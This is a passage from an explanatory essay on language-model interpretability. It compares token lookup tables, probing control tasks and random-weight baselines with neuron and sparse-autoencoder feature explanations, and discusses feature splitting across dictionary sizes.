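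Keys can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Predicting an activation at every "stop" would catch all the real activations (high recall) but include many false ones (low precision). Predicting activations only for "don't stop" would give high precision but low recall, because it would miss "won't stop".

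*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) avoids this trade-off by using patterns of flexible length. Its program starts from a passage that strongly activates a neuron and keeps only as many preceding tokens as are needed to retain half of the activation. It replaces each of these tokens with padding to find which ones matter. It then tries substitutes suggested by a small language model and keeps those that leave at least half of the activation. The resulting patterns are merged into a graph, with placeholders where any token will do. For example, one neuron in a six-layer model responds to "category: reptiles", and its activation also depends on whether "idae", the ending of names such as "Gekkonidae", appears at a variable distance before the phrase.

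They tested the graphs on every MLP neuron in this model, using the 20 passages that activated each neuron most. They built each graph from ten of these passages and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They compared the graphs with a token table and with a table whose keys were a token and the five tokens before it. F1 combines precision and recall.

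| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Token table | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 0 | Table with five earlier tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0 | Pattern graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Token table | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Table with five earlier tokens | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Pattern graph | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Token table | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Table with five earlier tokens | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
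| 5 | Pattern graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The token table's precision is low partly because it stores the highest activation seen on each token. If a neuron fired on a token once in the training passages, the table predicts that it will fire wherever that token appears. A table of mean activations would make fewer such mistakes. All the test passages also come from the extreme top of each neuron's range. These figures therefore can't be converted into token shares, but the layers can still be compared because the design is the same for all of them. The table's precision falls by more than half from the first layer to the last, which means that deep neurons more often fail to fire on tokens that activate them elsewhere.

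Foote and colleagues confirmed the trend by taking 100 neurons in each layer, removing earlier tokens step by step, and recording the activation that remained. Neurons in later layers needed a much longer context on average. The graphs also did worse in later layers, and the authors suggest that ten passages do not cover everything these neurons respond to.

### Token tables against written explanations

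A token table is also a useful control for explanations in words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. They usually scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and compared these scores with those of token tables and predictions based on weights.

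Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe one of the comparisons, which tested the original method against a table of each neuron's average activation per token and against explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. Scores were generally low, and were lower in deeper layers.

Without such a control, a good score is hard to interpret. For a neuron that detects the token "school", the explanation "the word 'school'" may score very well while adding nothing to the table. Neurons are more interesting when the table predicts their activations incorrectly. Bills and colleagues compared neurons with token baselines and found many that were not trivial, including some for similes.

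According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 neurons (about a third of a percent of the total) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions could explain after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 thus corresponds to 64%, and the layer 10 average of 0.147 corresponds to about 2%. Both shares are for the text used in scoring, which for layer 10 combined random passages with ones that strongly activate the neuron, so the layer 10 share could be quite different on ordinary text.

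Correlation also tends to penalize broad explanations only lightly. EleutherAI describes this way of scoring as biased towards recall, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" could score fairly well for the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, which they used less because it is expensive. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

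$$1-\frac{D(\text{predicted activations})}{D(\text{mean activation everywhere})}$$

Here $D$ is the average divergence from the probabilities of the unmodified model. Using a token table for the predictions would show how much of the neuron's effect the token accounts for, which may differ from how much of the variance it accounts for. In the "wait" example, the model's next word might depend heavily on whether the activation is 4 or 2.

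### Neurons that fit a table

Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons against simple descriptions in 2024. They trained no new models but used five versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random starting points, and searched for neurons that activate on the same inputs in all of them. In one version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their criterion. They then ran several hundred automatic tests on these neurons, each based on a yes-or-no label $y$ for every position, such as whether the token contains a digit. The score is

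$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(a\mid y=0)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(a\mid y=1)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of positions with the label. If the label depends only on the current token, this is the token share for a table with just two rows. Merging tokens into two groups can only lower the share, so a score of 0.9 guarantees a token share of at least 0.9. A low score guarantees nothing, because the unit may respond to a set of tokens that none of the tests describe.

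The most common type they found was the unigram neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These neurons occur mainly in the first two layers, often with several near duplicates. Some respond most strongly to a particular letter by itself and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. A table of means would capture these differences in strength, which a two-row table leaves out.

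A table of tokens also accurately predicts when the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the OPT models are on. The thresholds for counting a neuron as a detector amount to a precision and a recall of at least 95% for a rule that predicts from the token whether the neuron is on. For a neuron that is rarely on, the squared correlation is roughly the product of precision and recall, so the token accounts for at least about 90% of the variance in whether it is on. In the 66-billion-parameter model, detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens in total but no more than 1,500 in any one layer, because different layers detect largely different tokens.

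Neither study shows what a typical neuron represents. Gurnee and colleagues classified only about 1% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, chosen because they recur across models, and Voita and colleagues counted only neurons that passed strict cutoffs.

### Whole vectors

One can also ask how well a single vector per token describes everything the model represents at a position. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) builds a table of such vectors into the dictionary itself. The best-known measurement is older. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, collected the vectors of words that appear in at least five different contexts, using GPT-2 and two models that also read the text after a word, BERT and ELMo. For each word, the vectors form the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the measure is

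$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

This is the largest share of the vectors' total squared length that any single direction can account for. In these models, however, the vectors of all words point in broadly similar directions, so the measure is fairly high even for vectors from randomly chosen words. Ethayarajh subtracted that baseline and found that a single static vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations. Without the subtraction, the figure for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 was around 30%.

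This does not mean the token share is 5%, because the adjusted figure can be zero even when the token share is high. Suppose "wait" has the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and "the" has (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Ethayarajh's measure is 80% for each word and also 80% for the mixture, which is the baseline, so the adjusted figure is zero. The token means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the variance between tokens is 4, the variance within each token is 1, and the token share is 80%. With thousands of words pointing in different directions, the baseline would be much lower, so the result is still evidence that context matters a great deal.

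That work also found that the average cosine similarity between vectors of the same word in different contexts, after a similar adjustment, falls in the higher layers of all three models. It is among the lowest for words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few meanings but appear in many kinds of text. Variation within a token is therefore poor evidence that the model distinguishes senses of a word. The amount of variation also differs widely between tokens. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) reports a variance of 254.2 for "once" and 81.1 for "winked".

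Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied the law of total variance to vectors near the end of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Variation among occurrences of the same token made up 79–91% of the total in 13 models and 69% in GPT-2 XL, with no consistent trend by model size. Including rarer tokens, which expanded the sample from 559 tokens to about 24,000, lowered the figure for Pythia-6.9B only from 88.5% to 87.4%.

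Abrahao grouped positions by the next token, the one the model is about to predict. These percentages show that vectors before the same next token differ greatly. The share explained by the current token could be higher or lower than 100% minus these figures.

A vector with a low token share overall could still contain units that respond to single tokens. The variance of a vector is the sum of its variances along perpendicular directions, so its token share is the average of the token shares along those directions, weighted by their variance. A few directions could have a share close to 1 while the average stays near 0.1.

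Cagnetta and Acevedo standardised activations and measured how the average dot product between those at two positions in the same text falls as the distance between the positions grows. In Gemma 2 9B, it falls more slowly in deep layers than in early ones, and SAE features also stay active for longer in deep layers. This suggests that deeper layers carry more information about the surrounding text, but it doesn't prove it. Topic words cluster together, so a layer that gave more weight to them could show the same slow decline without using context.

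### When tokens and contexts go together

The same clustering creates a more general problem for token tables. Write $c$ for the kind of text before the current token. Then each entry in the table is

$$m(x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,f(c,x)$$

where $f(c,x)$ is the unit's mean activation on $x$ in that kind of text. Even if $f$ depends only on $c$, the entries differ between tokens, because some tokens occur mostly in one kind of text.

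The table can predict a feature well even when the feature does not depend on the current token. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 throughout French text and 0 elsewhere, and the sample is one tenth French and otherwise English. Suppose also that 80% of the positions in the French text hold tokens that never occur in the English text, while the rest hold tokens, such as commas, digits and names, that are equally common in both languages. The table then contains 1 for the purely French tokens, 0 for the purely English ones and 0.1 for the shared ones. The feature's token share is 80%, nearly as high as that of the "wait" unit. This problem arises in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in GPT-2 that are always active on non-English text. Token entropy, which measures how widely a unit's activations spread over different tokens, would be high for such a feature even though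 the table predicts it well.

A useful check is to recompute the share using only tokens that are common in both kinds of text. In this example it drops to zero, because the shared tokens all have the same mean activation while their individual activations vary between 0 and 1. Testing tokens in isolation can also help. If the feature is active on "les" in French text but not on "les" right after the start symbol, its activation depends on more than the token. If it is also active on "les" alone, the result is ambiguous, because a single French word may be enough for the model to infer the language.

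A low token share is ambiguous as well, as the positional neurons in the OPT models show. Voita and colleagues identified them by calculating the mutual information between position and whether a neuron is on:

$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r}+(1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $r_p$ is how often the neuron is on at position $p$, $r$ is how often it is on overall, and $T$ is the length of the text. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position and about 0.69 for one that is always on in the first half of every text and always off in the second. Voita and colleagues selected neurons that scored above 0.05. They used encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code so that a pattern specific to one kind of text would not mislead them.

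Some neurons depend mainly on the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. After shifting their labels by one position, they found many more neurons of this kind, mostly in layers 4 to 6. A table keyed on the previous token would predict these neurons well, while a table of current tokens would do poorly, though better than chance, since words like "but" often follow a comma.

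Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text, as in "ab…ab". No table with a fixed number of tokens could predict its activation, because the earlier occurrence can be any distance back. The activation depends only on whether the same tokens have occurred before, whatever they mean.

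## Controls that contain only token information

A token table tests one unit at a time, but researchers can also test a whole method by applying it to a control that contains little besides token identity. If the method does equally well on the control, its success on a real model is no evidence that the model has learned concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment with the same logic. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional situations. Correcting for the number of regions tested would have removed that result. Such corrections are often not enough for language models, because even a network with random weights carries information about its input. Results on a trained network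 can therefore be far above chance but no better than results on a random one.

### Random labels for words

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations may represent part of speech, or the probe may only have memorised which words are usually nouns.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing probes on control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part of speech, the labels are drawn from the 45 tags of the real task, so "love" might always be labeled a preposition. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez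 and colleagues still present this as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo and on an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's word embeddings as input. All figures are percentages.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
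| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

On layer 1 of ELMo, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its real accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and its control accuracy by 21.6. The larger probe can memorise labels for nearly all words, so its real accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6%, while real accuracy was still 97.2%.

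The untrained network does almost as well as ELMo's second layer on part-of-speech tagging, but control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on the second layer than on the untrained network. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must rely on something else that ELMo has learned, so the similar tagging accuracy doesn't show that the second layer encodes nothing about part of speech.

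High selectivity does not show that context matters, however. Suppose the embeddings of nouns all pointed roughly one way and those of verbs another. A linear probe would then do well on the real task and badly on random labels, even though nothing in the embeddings depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task has no such ambiguity, so the best way to solve it is to memorise the labels. Scoring the probe only on ambiguous words would be a better test for context, since identifying an ambiguous word isn't enough to determine its label.

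Control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. A low value may therefore just mean that word identity is hard to read from the activations.

### Random weights

The other kind of control removes what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded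 that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

The single-token features are easy to explain. An embedding is the product $e_x=E\,\mathbf 1_x$, where $E$ holds one column per token and $\mathbf 1_x$ has a one in the place of token $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$We_x=(WE)\,\mathbf 1_x$$

so each token still has a direction of its own, and the SAE can assign a feature to it. The nonlinear steps distort these directions but need not erase them.

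A random transformer is not a pure token control, because its attention heads still add an unselective mixture of earlier tokens at each position. This mixture may be the source of the uninterpretable features for LaTeX and code.

The shuffled model is a control for what activates features. It is less relevant to how features affect the model's output, because an SAE trained on MLP activations never uses the weights after those activations. In the trained model, the feature that activates on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues argue that this match between the feature's input and its effect must be a property of the model, since the SAE had no access to the later weights.

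### Fuzzing and detection scores

Bricken and colleagues judged the features of the shuffled model by eye. Comparing many models requires an automatic score, and two common ones come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). As in Bills and colleagues' method, a language model writes an explanation of each feature, and a scorer, also a language model, applies it to new passages. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

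Fuzzing can give high scores to explanations that only name tokens. Suppose the explanation for the mathematical "the" feature is just "the word 'the'". If the wrong marks fall on random tokens, the scorer can reject nearly all of them, so the explanation will score well on fuzzing. It will score badly on detection, because almost every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores. They also wrote their explanations from passages of only 32 tokens, and expected these to miss features that depend on longer contexts.

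### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these scores to models from the Pythia suite with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

| Variant | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
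| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

Each token has a fixed embedding in the first three variants, but the noise control gives a token such as "bank" a different vector each time it appears, so even token identity is lost.

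For each variant, they trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations, on the residual stream at a range of layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. The reported score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

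For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random models overlapped across layers, while the noise control's scores stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations also tended to be closer between the trained and random models than between either and the noise control.

Unlike the noise control, a random model has a fixed vector for each token, and this alone accounts for most of the score's rise above chance. A trained model also has everything it learned in training, but its average score is hardly different from the random model's.

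This did not depend much on the settings. Training on a billion tokens gave qualitatively similar results on two models, as did using dictionaries 16 to 128 times the activation size on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their explanations scored about as well as usual. This suggests that the average explanation score is a poor measure of what a dictionary has found.

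### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the features of trained models to be more complex, so they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_x$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $x$, counted over the passages that activate the feature most. The token distribution entropy is

$$H=-\sum_x p_x\log_2 p_x$$

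If all the activation is on one token, $H$ is 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over 16 tokens, each share is 1/16 and $H$ is 4 bits.

Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. It was high at every layer in the noise control, because tokens without a consistent vector cannot have features of their own.

Plotting entropy against fuzzing scores for Pythia-6.9B separates the trained model from the random ones much better than the scores alone do. In the random models, features with higher entropy, which were active on a wider variety of tokens, tended to have worse explanations. That relationship was weaker in the trained model, which also had features with both high entropy and high scores. The entropies of individual features appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of in bits.

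| Model | Layer | Active on | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | 16 | Numbers, for instance in street addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of people's names | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Step 0 | 28 | "old" | 0.000 | 0.971 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 24 | "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.960 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 28 | "&" | 0.000 | 1.000 |
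| Noise control | 12 | Assorted words and punctuation | 0.519 | 0.483 |

Heap and colleagues list two randomly sampled features for each layer and variant. The trained model's eight features from layer 16 upwards all have entropies between 0.414 and 0.738, while none of the 48 features from the three random models exceeds 0.367. Yet those eight have a lower average fuzzing score (0.79) than the 24 random-model features from the same layers (0.88). The sample is tiny, but it suggests how the averages can be similar, since a feature for "vegetables" is easier to explain than one for parts of names.

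Some high scores are also hard to believe. One feature in a re-randomised model is active on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez", but its explanation, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The mathematical "the" feature would have near-zero entropy even though it depends on context. Conversely, a lookup table can predict some high-entropy features well, such as the feature for French text and perhaps, in part, the numbers feature above. The noise control also shows that high entropy does not necessarily indicate abstraction.

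### What the overlap undermines

These results give reason to doubt that a high average score means a model has learned concepts. They don't show that context features are rare or illusory, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they are. The SAEs also didn't fail on the random models, because a random network, unlike the salmon's brain activity, which was pure noise, does represent which token it has received. "The word 'vegetables'" is therefore a correct description of a feature that responds to that word.

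Heap and colleagues sent word vectors through a random two-layer MLP and found that SAEs could rebuild the outputs with fewer active features than they needed for the inputs. Random layers may therefore make activations look sparser than their input, as well as passing on its structure. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the overlap this explains.

Language may be a particularly difficult case for such comparisons, because single words are both rare and meaningful. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where earlier work found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any one token.

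Model size matters too. Random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, automatic scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to explain. Dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole reason, since changing it within one model made little difference.

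Other measures separate trained from random models more clearly. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs of about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. Training the model raised the interpretability score only slightly but greatly improved results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify texts by properties such as sentiment. The random model scored better on one measure of how precisely features control a probe, but this comparison may be misleading because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

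*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. Keeping every feature's direction close to a random starting point gave an average interpretability score of 0.88 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This is further evidence that the score is insensitive, but it is not evidence about tokens and context, because the activations still contained everything the model had learned. Scores fell further when the encoder was fixed at random values, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

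Another test is whether a feature recurs when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it did in at most 5%. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable features thus tend to respond to surface forms. But many stable features respond to single words, so a feature that recurs in every run may still be a token detector.

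A more targeted control would randomise only part of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions reinitialising single blocks, among other options. For token identity, the natural choice would be to randomise the attention heads and keep the embeddings and MLPs, which would remove the model's learned ways of selecting earlier text. However, the trained MLPs would then receive inputs unlike those in training, so scores could drop either because of these unfamiliar inputs or because the learned attention is gone.

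## One word, many features: what dictionaries of different sizes show

Single-token features are common both in small dictionaries trained on a real model and in an SAE trained on a model with shuffled weights. This doesn't show that the real model represents little more than tokens, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and a feature that responds to one token in a small dictionary is often replaced by several more specific features in a larger one.

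Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They compared dictionaries of different sizes for their one-layer transformer, including 512, 4,096, 16,384 and 131,072 features, all with the same sparsity penalty. To trace a split, they calculated the cosine similarity between two features' activations twice, once over the tokens where the first feature is active and once over the tokens where the second is active. They linked the features if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. Using the larger value lets a narrow feature match a broad one that is also active on many other tokens.

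### "The" in different fields

The smallest dictionary has three features for technical writing, including one for "the" in mathematical prose. The dictionary with 16,384 features has separate versions of the "the" feature for different fields, and each promotes different nouns.

| Features in dictionary | Text in which "the" activates the feature | Nouns it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose in general | "denominator", "remainder", "theorem" |
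| 16,384 | Machine learning | "dataset", "classifier" |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | "quotient", "subgroup" |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | "gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime" |

One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. It has similar groups of features for "a", "of" and the full stop. The researchers had not expected this when they began studying one-layer models.

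Features both split and merge as the dictionary grows, and a narrow feature can overlap with several broad ones, so the families don't form a neat tree. Larger dictionaries also distinguish "the" from "a", since slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles.

### The letter P and base64

One small dictionary has a feature for " P", the token that begins a word like " Pattern" when the tokeniser splits it into " P" and "attern". The feature seems to be active on every instance of the token. This is odd because the model could learn what usually follows " P" through the direct path between embedding and unembedding, without using MLP neurons.

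Larger dictionaries contain many " P" features, each active in different contexts and with different effects on the next token. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the MLP responded to " P" in many different ways, with no plain " P" detector, and that the small dictionary had too few features to separate these responses. The evidence is a little less systematic than for "the", because they found the narrower " P" features by hand and not with the similarity measure.

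The token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the OPT models are neurons, not dictionary features, so a small dictionary cannot explain every single-token unit.

A context feature can split into several features in a larger dictionary, as the one for base64 does. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the next larger dictionary has many more.

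Of the three, one responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. These two promote much the same tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits far less because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits. For example, it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never separating the "8" from the "9". A single-digit token therefore can't be followed by another digit, even in a random string.

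The third feature seemed at first to follow no rule, but one clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the strings that activated each feature most. Those for the third feature contained readable text, while none of those for the other two did. The third feature therefore seems to respond to encoded text rather than other encoded data. Nobody had looked for this distinction, and a list of tokens would not have revealed it.

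### Reading a feature by what it predicts

The digit feature makes more sense once one knows which tokens it promotes, and the same is true of many features for "the". In a one-layer model, this way of reading features has a mathematical basis. The SAE rebuilds the MLP's activations as $b_d+\sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. After that come only the MLP's output weights $W_{\text{out}}$, the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$. If one approximates the normalisation by a fixed matrix $L$, the MLP changes the scores of the next token by about

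$$W_U L W_{\text{out}}\,b_d+\sum_i z_i\,(W_U L W_{\text{out}}\,d_i)$$

The term in brackets is the feature's unembedding projection, which $z_i$ scales. A dictionary for the activations is therefore also a dictionary for the changes the MLP makes to the prediction.

One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary raises the scores of words such as "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering", and we can describe it as active whenever the MLP raises the scores of these words together. Claude, which wrote the automatic explanations, described it as firing on "the", especially in materials science, which is a strange category of input. Most of the top examples are instances of "the" because the training data contains many physics papers, in which "the" often comes before such words. The feature also seems to be active at times on "each" and "with" in similar passages, which fits the description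 based on outputs better than the one based on "the".

This also helps explain why features come in clusters. Two features that promote nearly the same tokens, like those for base64 letters and digits, must have similar effects on the MLP's output, so they tend to have similar directions.

The output reading has limits, even in a one-layer model. SAE training minimises errors in the activations, but a small error there may produce a large error in the scores, or the reverse. Much of each feature's output list is also noise. Bricken and colleagues found two similar features, one in each of two separately trained one-layer transformers. Both respond to "pone", which stands for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both promote the full stop that follows. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights across the vocabulary are negatively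 correlated. Only the full stop has a high weight in both. The other weights matter little, because they affect tokens that were already implausible.

In a deeper model, the reading works best for the last layer, where only the unembedding follows the MLP. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that final-layer features in an eight-layer transformer resemble those of the one-layer model, because they often respond to single tokens and promote plausible next tokens. One is active on commas in emotionally charged text and promotes words for emotional states. This fits Liu and Deng's finding that more features have coherent output lists towards the end of the network.

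Earlier layers have token-in-context features too. Anthropic, which numbers the layers from 0 to 7, lists two in layer 4, one for "him" in emotionally intense scenes and one for "called" when someone speaks in anger, and one in layer 5 for "show" where the text is about evidence. What these features add to the residual stream passes through two or three more layers before the unembedding. The "him" feature might mainly pass on the mood of the scene to later layers, and then its direct effect on the next token would be a poor guide to its role. These examples come from a search for features relevant to safety, so we can't tell from them how common such features are.

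Researchers still interpret features in large models by their effects on the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe the passages that most activate a feature as the standard evidence for what it represents, but they also check which tokens the feature directly promotes. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability research, reports "motor neuron" features in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a "say smile" feature. The researchers recognised these features by the words they promote.

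### One feature or the sum of two

A dictionary can have a feature for "the" in physics even if the model doesn't. The model might represent "the" and physics separately and add the two together. Bricken and colleagues call this a compositional code, as opposed to a local code, in which the combination has its own representation.

An SAE may turn a compositional code into a local one because that lowers its sparsity penalty. Suppose the activations at "the" in a physics text are $p+q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that represent "the" and physics. If the SAE has a separate feature for each vector, both features have an activation of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and an activation of $\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

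Features that combine a word with a kind of text require a larger dictionary. Covering 100 words in 100 kinds of text takes 200 separate features but 10,000 combined ones. Only a large dictionary has room for many combinations, and its extra features would be best used for those that occur often, such as combinations with "the". Splitting could therefore occur even if the model always represented word and subject separately. In that case, a better way of training dictionaries might recover the separate parts.

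Bricken and colleagues nevertheless believe that the model uses a local code to some extent, because a sum limits what it can predict. If "the" and physics each add their own scores, then for every possible next token $y$

$$s(y)=s_{\text{the}}(y)+s_{\text{physics}}(y)$$

Suppose the ideal score for "Lagrangian" is 5 after "the" in physics, 1 after other words in physics, and 0 everywhere else, including after "the" in other text. Adding a physics term of 1 to a "the" term of 0 gives only 1 after "the" in physics, which is 4 too low. Adding 4 to the physics term would fix that but would also raise the score after every other word in physics. Adding it to the "the" term would raise the score after "the" in every kind of text. A unit that is active only when both conditions hold can add the missing 4 without changing the other scores. An MLP neuron can do this because a ReLU with a suitable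 bias outputs zero unless both inputs are present.

The lists of nouns are consistent with both codes. They show that the activations differ between fields in ways that affect the prediction, and this isn't an artefact of the SAE, because its training doesn't use the output weights. But if the model added separate vectors for "the" and physics, a feature that merged them would also promote physics nouns. To distinguish the codes, one would have to measure whether the MLP raises the score of "Lagrangian" after "the" in physics by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

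Some further evidence suggests that larger dictionaries uncover distinctions that the model makes. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the 4,096-feature dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The additional features therefore carry information that the model uses, though some may represent new things rather than finer versions of old ones. Features also recur in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The median feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary has a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are therefore less likely to be accidents of one training run, but an SAE that merges "the" with physics in one model would probably do so in the other too.

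The base64 feature for encoded text seems to me the most persuasive case, because the distinction is real, unexpected and hard to explain as a result of combining a token with a topic.

 

It is less clear whether splitting ever ends. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a large enough dictionary would recover and smaller dictionaries would summarise. They also consider that some features may form a continuum. Larger dictionaries could then keep dividing it indefinitely, and no number of features would be correct. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Anthropic looked for a dictionary size beyond which reconstruction stopped improving much, and found none.

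### Feature absorption

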